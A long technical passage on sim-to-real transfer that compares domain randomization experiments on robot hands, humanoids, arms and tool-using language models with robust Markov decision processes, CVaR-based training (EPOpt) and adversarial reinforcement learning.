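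The hand has touch sensors, but their readings also depend on things such as air pressure and temperature, which are hard to simulate. Instead of randomizing these readings, Andrychowicz and colleagues withheld them from the policy, which is a more direct way to follow Jakobi's reasoning and keep the policy from relying on them.

"Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation" trained five policies to find out which randomizations mattered and tested each ten times on the real hand, alternating between policies in case the hand's condition changed.

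| Training simulator | Median rotations | Best trial | Worst trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| All randomizations | 13 | 50 | 1 |
| No observation noise | 8.5 | 45 | 1 |
| No physics randomization | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| No added effects | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| No randomization | 0 | 6 | 0 |

This is much better evidence than the early demonstrations, because the policies differed only in their training worlds. The team trained each policy only once, but the difference between 13 and 0 is too large to attribute to an unlucky run. Observation noise appeared to matter little here, probably because the motion-capture system tracked the block precisely. When cameras tracked the block instead, leaving out the noise lowered the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

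Randomization did not close the gap between simulation and reality. The policy trained with the best randomization had a median of 50 rotations in simulation, the maximum possible, and 13 on the physical hand. A policy retrained on an eight-sided prism managed a median of 5. With a ball, the team could not get more than a few rotations in a row, which they suggest may be because they never randomized the parameters that govern rolling.

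The policy needed about 3 years of simulated experience to learn the task in simulation without randomization, and about 100 years to reach the same level with full randomization. On OpenAI's cluster of 6,144 processor cores, this raised the training time from about 1.5 hours to 50. The policy also had a memory, which matters for later sections. OpenAI later automated the choice of randomization ranges for a hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube.

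### Doors

Recent experiments use far better graphics and allow finer comparisons. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) taught a Unitree G1 humanoid to open doors using an ordinary color camera and its own joint sensors. They first trained a "teacher" policy that received the door's exact position in simulation. A second policy learned to imitate the teacher from images, then improved by reinforcement learning. The simulator varied the lighting and the door's type, size, surface materials, and hinge and handle resistance.

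The policy succeeded 83 percent of the time on real doors it had never encountered. Experienced human operators controlling the same robot remotely succeeded 80 percent of the time, and inexperienced ones 60 percent.

Xue and colleagues trained more policies to measure the effect of visual variety, and ran 120 trials of each on three kinds of door. These trials were apparently simulated, with unfamiliar textures, so they measure how well the policies handle new appearances more than how well they transfer to the real world.

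| Visual variation in training | Push, lever handle | Pull, lever handle | Push bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Solid colors and lighting | 67.5% | 65.8% | 70.0% |
| A tenth of the textures, and lighting | 79.2% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| All textures, no lighting variation | 73.3% | 55.8% | 76.7% |
| All textures and lighting | 85.8% | 80.8% | 85.0% |

Most of the benefit came from having some variation. Even with solid colors, close to what Tobin's team used, the robot succeeded about two thirds of the time. Going from a tenth of the textures to all of them added only 3 to 8 points, and each success rate came from 120 trials, so chance could explain the difference for any one kind of door. Removing the variation in lighting reduced success more, especially on doors the robot had to pull.

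### Which variations matter most

In a larger study, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran more than 10,000 trials on real robot arms. A vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns a camera image and a written instruction into movements, controlled the arms. The researchers trained the model on simulated demonstrations of five tasks, such as stacking bowls and pressing a bell, and varied one factor at a time. The figures below are averages over the five tasks.

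| Varied in the training simulator | Real-world success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Distracting objects | 8% |
| Lighting | 13% |
| Background | 15% |
| Camera position | 21% |
| Table height | 27% |
| All five | 38% |

Varying table height and camera position helped most, although neither makes the image look more varied in the usual sense. A likely reason is that a policy trained at one table height can memorize how far to lower the arm. When the height changes between demonstrations, the policy has to work out the distance from the image instead. In Jakobi's terms, the fixed table height was an implementation aspect that nobody had thought to vary. The ranking partly reflects how widely Jin and colleagues varied each factor and how far their real setup differed from the simulated one, so it may not hold in another laboratory.

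They also found that changing the background at every time step worked better than changing it once per episode, by 2 to 13 percentage points depending on the task. This only seems to contradict the rule that variation should happen between trials. The rule was a warning against noise that has the same character in every trial, and a policy can't easily exploit a background that changes at every step. A simpler explanation may also be that one background per episode provides too little variety. With 100 demonstrations per task, it gives the model at most 100 backgrounds, and Tobin's team had needed about 1,000 textures.

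These policies learned by imitation, so randomization averaged their copying errors over many worlds and did not directly maximize average return. Jin and colleagues then added reinforcement learning in simulation. Average real-world success was 5.6 percent for a policy trained only to imitate clean demonstrations, 33.4 percent after reinforcement learning without randomization, and 42.8 percent after reinforcement learning with it. Most of the improvement, about 28 points, came from reinforcement learning itself, and randomization added about 9 more.

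Varying physical properties can also help with hardware the policy has never controlled. In *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026), randomizing the motor controllers' settings and object sizes consistently improved results on new robot hands, especially those that differed most from the hands used in training.

### Language models that use tools

The method can also be used without a physical robot. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied it to language models that use software tools. Such a model reads a request and a list of tools, picks a tool, and fills in its inputs. Test questions are usually tidy, but in real use people make typing errors, tools have confusing names, and servers fail.

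Zhou and colleagues tested 21 models on 199 tasks, which they disturbed in 22 ways, each based on a documented software fault or a published study. Typing errors and rewordings lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, and decoy tools typically lowered it by 10 to 20. Server errors lowered it by about 30 points, and misleading information about a tool's speed or cost by about 40. Larger models were not reliably more robust. The largest had 32 billion parameters and the only closed model was OpenAI's older o4-mini, so the results may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

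They then retrained a 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, replacing its clean training examples with disturbed ones. Its accuracy on disturbed tasks was 46.3 percent, compared with 40.4 percent for the same model trained on clean examples. On clean tasks, its accuracy was 64.3 percent, compared with 63.8. That difference was not detectable, though with only 199 tasks, a loss of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

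The training examples contained no server errors, because the training data was fixed text and an error only occurs when a tool runs. Even so, the retrained model's success rate after a server error rose from about 32 to 41 percent. Failures with no second attempt fell from 380 to about 240, while failures with a wrong second attempt rose from 428 to about 460, so part of the change came from the model trying again more often.

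Randomization helped somewhat with a disturbance outside the training range, but including that disturbance in training helped more. Training only on altered text and decoy tools raised accuracy on tasks with misleading tool information from 18.8 to 23.0 percent. Including misleading information in a training set of the same size raised it to 30.3 percent. Training did not change the harm done by decoy tools, even though decoys were in the training data. The disturbed test tasks were artificial, so the study measured robustness to imitations of real faults.

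### Rare disasters

A policy can have a high average score and still do terribly in a few worlds. Suppose one policy scores 100 in 99 percent of worlds and −900 in the remaining 1 percent, while another scores 88 everywhere. Their averages are 90 and 88, so training for the average selects the first. If the low score represents a robot falling down a staircase, many people would prefer the second.

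The experiments contain milder versions of this problem. The agents that Slaoui and colleagues trained on random colors did well on some colors and badly on others. OpenAI's hand averaged 18.8 rotations, but it completed 50 in one trial and dropped or lost the block after a single rotation in another. (All ten trials used the same hand, so they show the role of luck within one world, not differences between worlds.)

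Defenders of the average reply that it takes little computation to optimize, because every episode contributes to the gradient estimate, whichever world it comes from. A method that learns only from the worst tenth of worlds has to discard nine episodes out of ten or find a way to predict which worlds will be hard. Training on the average also benefits directly from faster computers. He and Xu report that around 2021, simulators that ran both physics and learning on one graphics processor became 100 to 1,000 times faster than earlier systems. With thousands of simulated robots in parallel, another team trained ANYmal to walk on rough ground in about 20 minutes. At such speeds, it is often practical to train on 30 times as much experience, as OpenAI's hand required.

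Designers can also penalize disasters in the reward. Andrychowicz and colleagues gave the robot hand 5 points for reaching a target and took away 20 for dropping the block. The average return then already accounts for drops, and if the penalties and the probabilities are right, there is a good argument for maximizing it.

More computing power solves only part of the problem. If a dangerous world has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a run of 250,000 episodes, like the 11-minute walking run described earlier, will include it about 25 times, but its weight in the average will still be 1 in 10,000. A change to the policy that gains one point in every other world will therefore raise the average even if it loses almost 10,000 points in the dangerous one. That trade may be reasonable if the probability comes from measurements, but the ranges in most of these experiments came from engineering judgment.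 Engineers can give dangerous worlds more weight by sampling them more often, but first they have to know which worlds are dangerous.

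## The case for guarding against the worst case: robust Markov decision processes

Supporters of robust Markov decision processes, or robust MDPs, want protection even from dangerous worlds that nobody has identified in advance. Engineers specify which worlds are possible, but not how probable each one is. An algorithm then finds the policy with the highest guaranteed return, which is its return in the possible world where it performs worst. The case is strongest where a single failure would do great harm, or where nobody has the data to estimate how often each world occurs. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) lists applications in medical decisions, hospital operations, energy systems and the disruption of nuclear weapons projects.

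Suppose a robot can take a safe action that gives a reward of 7, or a risky one that gives 10 with probability p and nothing otherwise. The best estimate of p is 0.8, but engineers are sure only that it lies between 0.6 and 0.9. Anyone who trusts the estimate picks the risky action, since its expected reward is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robust choice is the safe action, because the risky one's expected reward could be as low as 0.6 × 10 = 6. This choice depends only on the lower end of the range, not on the best estimate or the upper end, and would change if the lower end rose above 0.7.

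The general objective is

max over π of ( min over P in U of V^π(P) )

Here P is a complete set of transition probabilities, V^π(P) is the expected return of policy π under P, and the uncertainty set U contains every P that the policy must be prepared for. Each simulator setting ξ produces one P, so a training range of settings produces an uncertainty set. Theorists often describe the minimum as the choice of an imaginary adversary who sees the policy and then picks the P that gives it the lowest expected return.

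### Choosing the worst case separately in each state

Satia and Lave published the first paper on robust MDPs in 1973. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, lecture notes by Grand-Clément (2026), Satia and Lave let the adversary choose the probabilities for each state and action separately, and noted the similarity to the two-player games that Shapley had analyzed in 1953. In 2005, Nilim and El Ghaoui, and separately Iyengar, developed efficient algorithms for sets of probabilities with this structure. Wiesemann and colleagues extended the theory to a broader kind of set in 2013, and showed how hard the problem is for general sets.

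The assumption that makes these problems solvable is rectangularity. The name comes from geometry: in a rectangle, x can take any value in one interval and y any value in another, with no link between them. It has two versions:

- In an **sa-rectangular** set, the adversary picks the probabilities for each state s and action a from their own set U(s,a), regardless of its choices elsewhere.
- In an **s-rectangular** set, the adversary still picks separately for each state, but the set U(s) can link the probabilities of different actions in that state.

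Suppose an obstacle blocks the robot's path, and exactly one side of it is icy. Passing on the dry side scores 1 and passing on the icy side scores 0. An s-rectangular set can express that only one side is icy. Always going left or always going right then scores 0 in the worst case, but tossing a coin scores 0.5 on average wherever the ice is. In an sa-rectangular set, the adversary can put ice on both sides, so no policy guarantees more than 0.

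The best policy for an s-rectangular set may therefore have to act at random. For an sa-rectangular set, some best policy always takes a single fixed action in each state. (The theory for s-rectangular sets also assumes that the set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Without this, the best policy may need a memory.)

Ho and colleagues write that s-rectangular sets typically lead to better policies because the links between actions restrict the adversary, but this depends on how large the set is. In *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Chen and Si (2026) let the transition probabilities for each action shift by up to δ in the sa-rectangular case. In the s-rectangular case, the adversary has a total shift of δ times the number of actions, and can apply all of it to one action. That s-rectangular set contains the sa-rectangular one,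 so its guarantee can't be higher.

### The robust Bellman equation

In an ordinary MDP, the value of a state is the best return achievable from there. The Bellman equation expresses it through the values of the states that can come next. The robust version adds a minimum. Most of the theory covers tasks with no fixed end and multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so that the total stays finite. For an sa-rectangular set, the best guaranteed return V(s) from state s satisfies

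V(s) = max over a of ( min over P(s,a) in U(s,a) of Σ P(s,a,s') · [ R(s,a,s') + γ V(s') ] )

where the sum runs over the possible next states s'. For an s-rectangular set, the maximum runs over the probabilities with which the policy takes each action, and the minimum over U(s).

Robust value iteration solves the sa-rectangular equation as follows:

1. Start with any guess for the value of every state, such as zero.
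2. For each state and action, find the probabilities in U(s,a) that make the sum smallest. If the set allows an interval for each probability, this means shifting as much probability as the intervals permit toward the worst next states.
3. Set the new value of each state to the highest of these minimums.
4. Repeat until no value changes by more than ε(1 − γ). Every value is then within ε of the correct one.
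5. In each state, choose the action with the highest minimum.

To see why this converges, suppose two guesses differ by at most d in any state. For a fixed action and fixed probabilities, the two sums then differ by at most γd, because each contains a weighted average of the next states' values, multiplied by γ. Taking the minimum over probabilities and the maximum over actions cannot increase this bound. An update leaves the correct solution unchanged, so if one guess is the correct solution, each update shrinks the other's largest error to at most γ times what it was.

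If the robot in the earlier example faces the same choice at every step and γ is 0.9, the successive values are 7, 13.3, 18.97 and so on, approaching 70. The error starts at 70 and falls below 1 after 41 updates. A discount factor closer to 1 slows convergence and makes the final policy more sensitive to remaining errors in the values. Grand-Clément shows that a policy based on values within ε of the correct ones can fall short of the best guarantee by up to 2εγ/(1 − γ), which is 18ε for γ = 0.9 and 198ε for γ = 0.99.

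Under these assumptions, the solution also identifies a worst-case world P* in the uncertainty set, for which the robust policy is optimal in the ordinary sense. The robust policy is therefore specialized to one pessimistic simulator, which in the example is the one with p = 0.6.

### What fails without rectangularity

The equation works because the adversary can choose the worst probabilities in one state without affecting its options in any other. A robot's mass violates this condition because it is the same in every state. When the uncertainty set links different states, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves all large instances in a reasonable time.

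Grand-Clément proves this with an argument adapted from Goh and colleagues. It starts from the classic puzzle of whether n towns joined by one-way roads have a round trip that visits every town exactly once. In the corresponding robust MDP, the towns are the states, the policy has no choices, and each visit to the home town, where the process starts, gives a reward of 1. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities on the roads into each town must add up to 1, just as those on the roads out of it do. This condition links the adversary's choices at different towns and limits the average time between visits home to n steps.

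The adversary tries to delay visits home as long as possible. The lowest possible return is 1/(1 − γ^n), which it can achieve only if the process always returns home after exactly n steps, and that requires a round trip through all the towns. A fast method for computing the worst case would therefore solve the puzzle, which is NP-hard. Without the condition on incoming roads, the adversary could treat each town separately, and the worst case would be easy to compute.

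Links between states can also make the best action depend on where the robot might have started. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément's notes, a robot starts on patch A or patch B and takes one action. The rewards on both patches depend on the same unknown p, which lies between 0 and 1. On A the robot earns 1 − p whatever it does. On B it can stand still and earn 0, or place a bet that earns 2p − 1 on average.

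A robot that always starts on B should stand still, because the bet could lose 1. But suppose the robot starts on A or B with equal probability. If it stands still on B, it guarantees nothing, since p could be 1 and A would then also pay 0. If it bets half the time on B, its average is

½(1 − p) + ½ · ½(2p − 1) = ¼

for every value of p. The bet works as insurance, because it pays best in the worlds where A pays worst. No single policy is best for both starting conditions, so no method that assigns each state one best rule can be right for both.

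Ordinary MDPs and robust MDPs with convex s-rectangular uncertainty sets always have a policy that is optimal from every starting distribution. Grand-Clément also proves that the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors only if the uncertainty set is s-rectangular once all mixtures of its members are included. For other sets, the optimal policy may have to depend on the robot's history.

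### What the assumption costs

Rectangularity can make a problem look much worse than it is. Suppose a robot crosses two patches of ground and receives a reward of p on the first and 1 − p on the second, where p is unknown but the same for both. The total is always 1. But a rectangular adversary can set p to 0 on the first patch and to 1 on the second, so the robust Bellman equation gives a guaranteed return of 0.

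Making a set rectangular adds worlds to it and removes none, so the guarantee can be too low but never too high. A guarantee that is too low can still lead to bad decisions. If a detour around both patches gives a reward of 0.5, a robot that plans with the rectangular set will take the detour and give up a certain reward of 1.

For a robot of uncertain mass, a rectangular set includes worlds in which the robot is heavy whenever it jumps and light whenever it needs grip. Domain randomization usually avoids such worlds by keeping the mass fixed during an episode. Rectangular sets are a better fit for uncertainty about the floor, which can be wet in one place and dry in another and can change while the robot is walking. Grand-Clément shows that for a convex s-rectangular set, the best guaranteed return is the same whether the adversary chooses probabilities from the set once or chooses again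 at every step.

Several models relax rectangularity. In factor models, which Goyal and Grand-Clément studied in 2023, each transition distribution is a mixture of a few unknown distributions, the factors, in known proportions:

P(s,a) = u_1(s,a) · w_1 + … + u_r(s,a) · w_r

The adversary chooses the factors w_1 to w_r, and each choice affects many states at once. These models are easy to solve if the reward depends only on the current state and action. The adversary then does best by sending the robot to low-value states, and the same factors achieve this wherever the robot is. The rectangular version of the set gives the same guarantee.

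If the reward also depends on the next state, finding the worst case is NP-hard even with a single factor. Grand-Clément found the proof with OpenAI's ChatGPT. The two-patch example does not fall under the easy case, because the value of p that is worst on one patch is best on the other.

Another model, called Lightning Does Not Strike Twice, limits how often the adversary may depart from the nominal probabilities in one episode. If the nominal p is 0.5, each patch has an expected reward of 0.5 without a departure. An adversary with one departure can reduce only one patch to 0, so the guaranteed total is 0.5, halfway between the rectangular answer and the true value. The algorithm for solving this model adds the number of departures so far to the state, so allowing k departures creates k + 1 copies of the original problem.

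Mannor and colleagues generalized this idea in 2016 with k-rectangular sets, where the remaining states can have at most k different sets of possibilities, depending on what has happened so far. If p can take only the 11 values 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, about a dozen copies of each state are enough to track it. The adversary must then use the same p on both patches, and the guarantee is the correct value of 1.

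Both models assume that the agent observes the transition probabilities themselves after each step. This is a serious limitation for robots, because a robot that slips observes only the slip and can't tell a slippery floor from bad luck on a normal one. The number of copies can also become very large, and k-rectangular sets require a task with a fixed number of steps.

### Setting the size of the set from data

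The usual uncertainty set is a ball around an estimate. Engineers record transitions, compute the observed frequencies P̂(s,a), and include every distribution within some distance of them. The radius can be smaller for state-action pairs with more data.

If the set contains the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, the policy's guarantee holds with at least that confidence. Let z be the guaranteed return that the algorithm computes. Then

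Pr( V^π(P_true) ≥ z ) ≥ Pr( P_true is in U )

because z is the policy's lowest return over all of U, so the true return cannot be below z when P_true is in U. Grand-Clément calls this a percentile guarantee.

For the risky action, Hoeffding's inequality provides a radius of √( ln(2/α) / 2n ). After n independent trials, the true p lies within this distance of the observed frequency with probability at least 1 − α. If the robot succeeds in 40 of 50 trials, the 95 percent range is 0.61 to 0.99, so the safe action remains the robust choice. The range narrows as evidence accumulates, which makes the robust rule less cautious. If the success rate stays at 0.8, the lower end passes 0.7 at about 185 trials, and the robust choice changes to the risky action.

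When many probabilities are unknown, all their ranges must hold at once. For 1,000 probabilities, with 185 trials each, the same inequality widens each range from about ±0.10 to ±0.17. That increase is modest, but rectangularity adds a larger one because it lets the adversary put all 1,000 probabilities at their least favorable ends together, even though errors in independent estimates would mostly point in different directions.

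The percentile guarantee covers only sampling error. If the data come from a simulator, more samples shrink the set around the simulator's probabilities, which may differ from the real world's. To cover that difference, engineers need measurements from the real robot or must rely on judgment.

The measure of distance also affects which transitions a set can include. Many sets use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. As Lu and colleagues define them, these sets contain only transitions that have some probability in the nominal model. If a simulated cable can never twist, it does not twist in any world in the set, however large the radius. Total variation measures how much probability has moved, and the Wasserstein distance also measures how far it has moved. Sets based on either one can include transitions that the simulator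 leaves out.

Too large a radius can also reduce robustness. In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) took a trained controller for a simulated hopping robot and made it plan against harmful changes to its predicted next states. They tested it with altered torso masses. Robustness improved as the allowed change grew, stayed steady between 0.045 and 0.075, and fell at 0.12. They found these values by trying several in the altered environments, which engineers cannot do safely in the real world.

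Engineers who have rough probabilities for different worlds can use them without fully trusting them by optimizing conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average return over a chosen fraction of cases with the lowest returns. CVaR equals the lowest expected return over all distributions that multiply each case's probability by at most a certain factor, which is ten when the chosen fraction is the worst tenth.

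In the earlier example of rare disasters, the policy with the higher average scored −900 in 1 percent of worlds and 100 in the rest. Its worst tenth of worlds includes the 1 percent that are disasters and another 9 percent where it scores 100, so its average there is 0. Raising the probability of disaster from 0.01 to 0.1 gives the same average: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 900 = 0. The steadier policy still scores 88, so CVaR selects it. However, when CVaR is applied to the total return of an episode, the corresponding uncertainty set links transitions from different states, so it is not rectangular and robust value iteration does not apply to it directly.

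### Recent results on computing and learning robust policies

Many recent papers call the field distributionally robust reinforcement learning. In a distributionally robust MDP, the transition probabilities are random, and engineers only partly know their distribution. If new probabilities are drawn at every step, independently for each state, only their average affects the return. Grand-Clément uses this to reduce the problem to an ordinary robust MDP whose uncertainty set contains the possible averages.

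The reduction does not work for domain randomization, which usually draws a world once per episode. Finding the policy with the best average return is then intractable in general, even with only two possible worlds. Rectangular robust MDPs have an advantage in theory, because algorithms can find their optimal policies to any desired accuracy. In practice, gradient methods often find policies with good average returns, but without that guarantee.

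Ho and colleagues made s-rectangular problems much faster to solve. These are harder than sa-rectangular problems because the policy may mix actions while the adversary divides a budget of changes among them. For each action, their method computes the smallest change in transition probabilities that would lower the action's value to a given level. If these changes add up to no more than the budget, the adversary can hold the state's value to that level. The method then searches for the lowest level the adversary can reach. It ran several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial solvers and is often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving an ordinary MDP.

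Other work asks how much data an algorithm needs to find a good robust policy. Lu and colleagues study the long-run average reward instead of the discounted total, and assume that the learner can sample a next state from any state and action, as a simulator allows. They proved the first bounds of this kind for s-rectangular sets, and for sa-rectangular sets without strong assumptions about how the system moves between states. To find a policy within ε of the best, their algorithm needs a number of samples that grows as

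|S| · |A| · span² / (p_min² · ε²)

up to constants and logarithms. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, p_min is the smallest nonzero transition probability in the nominal model, and the span measures how much better it is to start in the best state than in the worst.

With 1,000 states, 10 actions, a span of 10, a p_min of 0.01 and an ε of 0.1, the formula gives a trillion samples. Collecting them would take about a month at the speed of the walking simulation that ran 250 million steps in 11 minutes. Most of them are needed because some transitions are rare. Lu and colleagues also report a bound by Yang and colleagues (2026) that does not include p_min. It covers only sa-rectangular sets based on total variation, and it assumes that every policy eventually settles into a single group of connected states. For the same numbers and a radius of 0.1, it gives 20 million samples,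 or less than a minute of simulation. Both figures omit constants and are upper limits, so an algorithm may need far fewer samples on a particular problem.

Even 1,000 states are very few for a robot. Dividing the angle of each of 12 joints into ten intervals gives a trillion states, before counting speeds. In *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation*, Gu, He and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by describing each state and action with d numerical features. They proved that over K episodes of H steps, their algorithm's average shortfall from the best robust policy is at most proportional to d²H²/√K, up to logarithmic factors. This bound does not include the number of states, and it halves when the number of episodes quadruples.

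Earlier algorithms of this type had to find the highest-valued action at every step, which is impractical when actions are continuous, as motor commands are. Gu and colleagues' algorithm instead adjusts action probabilities gradually and keeps the policy close to a reference policy. But their proof requires every transition distribution to be a mixture of d unknown distributions in known proportions, as in the factor models. They tested the algorithm on a simulated MDP built to meet this condition. Nobody knows a small set of features that would meet it exactly for a walking robot.

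## Training against an adversary in simulation

Robust value iteration is impractical for a walking robot, so researchers who want worst-case protection for neural networks approximate the adversary's choice. They can keep domain randomization and learn only from the worst runs, or train a second neural network to make the simulated world harder. Neither approach keeps the guarantee of robust value iteration, because nobody can check whether training found the true worst case.

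### Learning from the worst runs

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, maximize the conditional value at risk over simulated worlds:

CVaR_ε(π) = E( V^π(ξ) | V^π(ξ) ≤ q_ε )

Here q_ε is the return that the policy fails to exceed in a fraction ε of the worlds. Setting ε to 1 gives ordinary domain randomization, and lowering it toward 0 approaches the worst case. Each update has three steps:

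1. Draw 240 simulator settings from p and run one episode in each, as in domain randomization.
2. Keep the fraction ε of episodes with the lowest returns, which is 24 of them if ε is 0.1.
3. Update the policy on those episodes with an ordinary policy gradient method.

Suppose a policy's returns in ten simulated worlds are 9, 8, 8, 7, 7, 6, 6, 5, 3 and 1, with an average of 6. With ε = 0.2, EPOpt keeps only the 3 and the 1, whose average, the CVaR, is 2. Now suppose a change to the policy raises those two returns by 2 each and lowers the other eight by 1 each. The average over all ten falls to 5.6, so training to maximize the average would not favor the change. But the two lowest returns are now 3 and 4, so the CVaR rises to 3.5. The world that now scores 4 scored 5 before and was outside the worst group, so EPOpt has to select the group again at every update.

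EPOpt runs only one episode in each world, so a low return can come from an unlucky start as well as a difficult world. In practice, it trains the policy against both.

A small ε makes learning unstable at the beginning. A policy gradient makes the actions in good runs more likely and those in bad runs less likely, so a learner that receives only bad runs has few successful actions to reinforce. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used ε = 1 for the first 100 updates and the smaller value for the next 100. They also compared each kept run with a baseline fitted only to the kept runs, so a run counted as good if it did better than the other bad runs. Performance fell quickly when they trained without a baseline.

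They trained a simulated one-legged hopping robot this way, varying the floor's friction and the robot's torso mass, joint damping and joint inertia, then tested it on a grid of these settings.

| Training | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-guess world only | 1710 | 352 | 414 | 1323 |
| ε = 1 (average) | 3224 | 1198 | 1354 | 3461 |
| ε = 0.5 | 3122 | 984 | 1196 | 3430 |
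| ε = 0.1 | 3063 | 1618 | 2848 | 3286 |
| ε = 0.05 | 2889 | 1662 | 2633 | 2939 |

With the same number of simulated runs at each setting, lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 more than doubled the 10th percentile and reduced the mean by 5 percent. Lowering it further to 0.05 gained almost nothing, perhaps because each update was then based on only 12 runs. At least for this robot, these results weaken the objection that learning from the worst tenth wastes nine episodes out of ten.

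The policy also tolerated a range of torso masses when training kept mass fixed and varied only the other three quantities, though less well than when mass varied too. EPOpt can also correct the distribution p with data from the target world. In a test with a second simulator as the target, EPOpt found a good policy after 11 episodes there, while learning from scratch would have taken more than 20,000.

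### A second network that applies forces

EPOpt can learn only from the hard worlds it happens to draw. With 240 draws per update, the 1-in-10,000 world from the earlier example would appear about once every 42 updates. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method, usually called RARL, that instead trains a second network, the adversary, to find difficult conditions.

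They treat modeling errors as missing forces. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect resembles an extra force on the foot, directed against its motion. A policy that withstands well-chosen forces might then also withstand errors in friction or mass, without anyone having to list those errors beforehand. The objective is

max over π of ( min over ν of E( Σ r(s_t, a_t, w_t) ) )

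where π chooses the robot's action a_t and the adversary ν chooses a force w_t of limited size. The adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's. Training alternates between the two:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and train the policy against it.
2. Hold the policy fixed and train the adversary to lower its return.
3. Repeat until neither improves, then deploy the policy without the adversary.

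The limit on the force has a role like that of ε in EPOpt, since a stronger adversary concentrates training on worse outcomes.

Pinto and colleagues chose where the adversary could push each of five simulated machines: the middle of a pendulum balanced on a cart, the center of a swimmer, the foot of a hopper, both feet of a walker, and the torso and both feet of a "half-cheetah", a flat two-legged runner. The adversary learned some subtle attacks. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pendulum, the adversary pushed the pendulum in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further to stay under it. A push the other way would have been easier to correct, because the cart could have slowed down. When the hopper's foot was on the ground, the adversary pushed it upward, which reduced its grip.

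For each task, they trained 50 policies with the adversary and 50 without, and ran all the tests in simulation. In the undisturbed simulator, the best policy trained with an adversary scored 7 percent higher on the half-cheetah and 8 percent higher on the walker, with practically no difference on the other three tasks. Policies trained with an adversary also generally scored higher when the test changed the machine's mass or friction, although the adversary had never changed either. This supports the idea that forces can stand in for errors in other quantities. But the other policies were trained without any disturbances, so the comparison does not show whether random forces would have helped as much.

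### How the contest can fail

A small example shows why alternating training may never settle. Suppose a robot walks east in a wind w between −1 (from the south) and 1 (from the north), and leans by an amount x in the same range. Its return is −(x − w)², so it does best when the lean matches the wind. If the adversary always chooses a full north wind, the policy learns x = 1. The adversary then switches to a full south wind, the return drops to −4, and the policy learns x = −1. The adversary switches back, and the cycle repeats. Walking upright, with x = 0, would guarantee a return of at least −1 in any wind, but the policy doesn't settle there because each phase trains it against wind from only one direction.

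Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) use the wind example in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* to explain overfitting to one adversary. A robot that has learned to lean into a north wind will still lean when the wind is gone, and may fall over. Adding randomness to the adversary's individual pushes doesn't solve the problem, because pushes that vary around zero mostly cancel out and never add up to a strong, steady wind. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) notes that the solution to the game between policy and adversary can be prohibitively hard to find with deep networks. It addresses this by rewarding both players for keeping their actions varied.

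An adversary can also be too strong. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that in the extreme case the policy can never succeed. It then gets no useful signal to learn from. *Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) addresses this with a method called CoDRA, which changes the objective to total cost divided by total squared force. The policy minimizes this ratio and the adversary maximizes it. Doubling the force quadruples the denominator, so the adversary gains only if the cost more than quadruples.

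*Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) argues that a policy attacked at every step can learn to recognize the attack and move too cautiously, without fixing its actual weaknesses. The paper's adversary can disturb both the robot's observations and its motor commands, but it is penalized by λ for each step on which it does so, so it has to find the few moments when the robot is easiest to topple. With the resulting policies, a real Unitree G1 humanoid crossed difficult terrain and followed fast whole-body movements.

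*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) avoids the alternation by training on a series of ordinary learning problems and searching the training range for the worst world. With an exhaustive grid search, the method's worst-case scores were on average about twice those of M2TD3, a leading method in which an adversary sets the simulator's parameters. Such a search is practical only when few parameters vary.

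### Populations of adversaries

Vinitsky and colleagues tried to prevent overfitting by training several adversaries at once. They drew one at random at the start of each episode, and each adversary learned only from the episodes in which it was drawn. In the wind example, if half the episodes had a north wind and half had a south wind, the best lean would be x = 0, because it scores −1 in both winds, while leaning fully either way averages −2.

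To check for overfitting, the team tested policies against adversaries from other training runs. Policies trained with one adversary did well against their own but very badly against the others, while policies trained with three did well against both their own adversaries and the others. Because the three adversaries might have been weaker, the team also tested the policies in worlds with changed mass and friction. For each robot, the first row of the table gives the average return over the range on which the randomized policy had trained. The second row gives the average on eight new tests, with high friction on some body parts and low friction on others.

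| Robot and test | No variation | Randomization | One adversary | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, training range | 1182 | 2662 | 1094 | 2039 | 2021 |
| Hopper, new tests | 472 | 1636 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 |
| Half-cheetah, training range | 5659 | 3864 | 5593 | 5912 | 6323 |
| Half-cheetah, new tests | 5592 | 3656 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 |
| Ant, training range | 6336 | 6743 | 6349 | 6432 | 6438 |
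| Ant, new tests | 2908 | 3613 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 |

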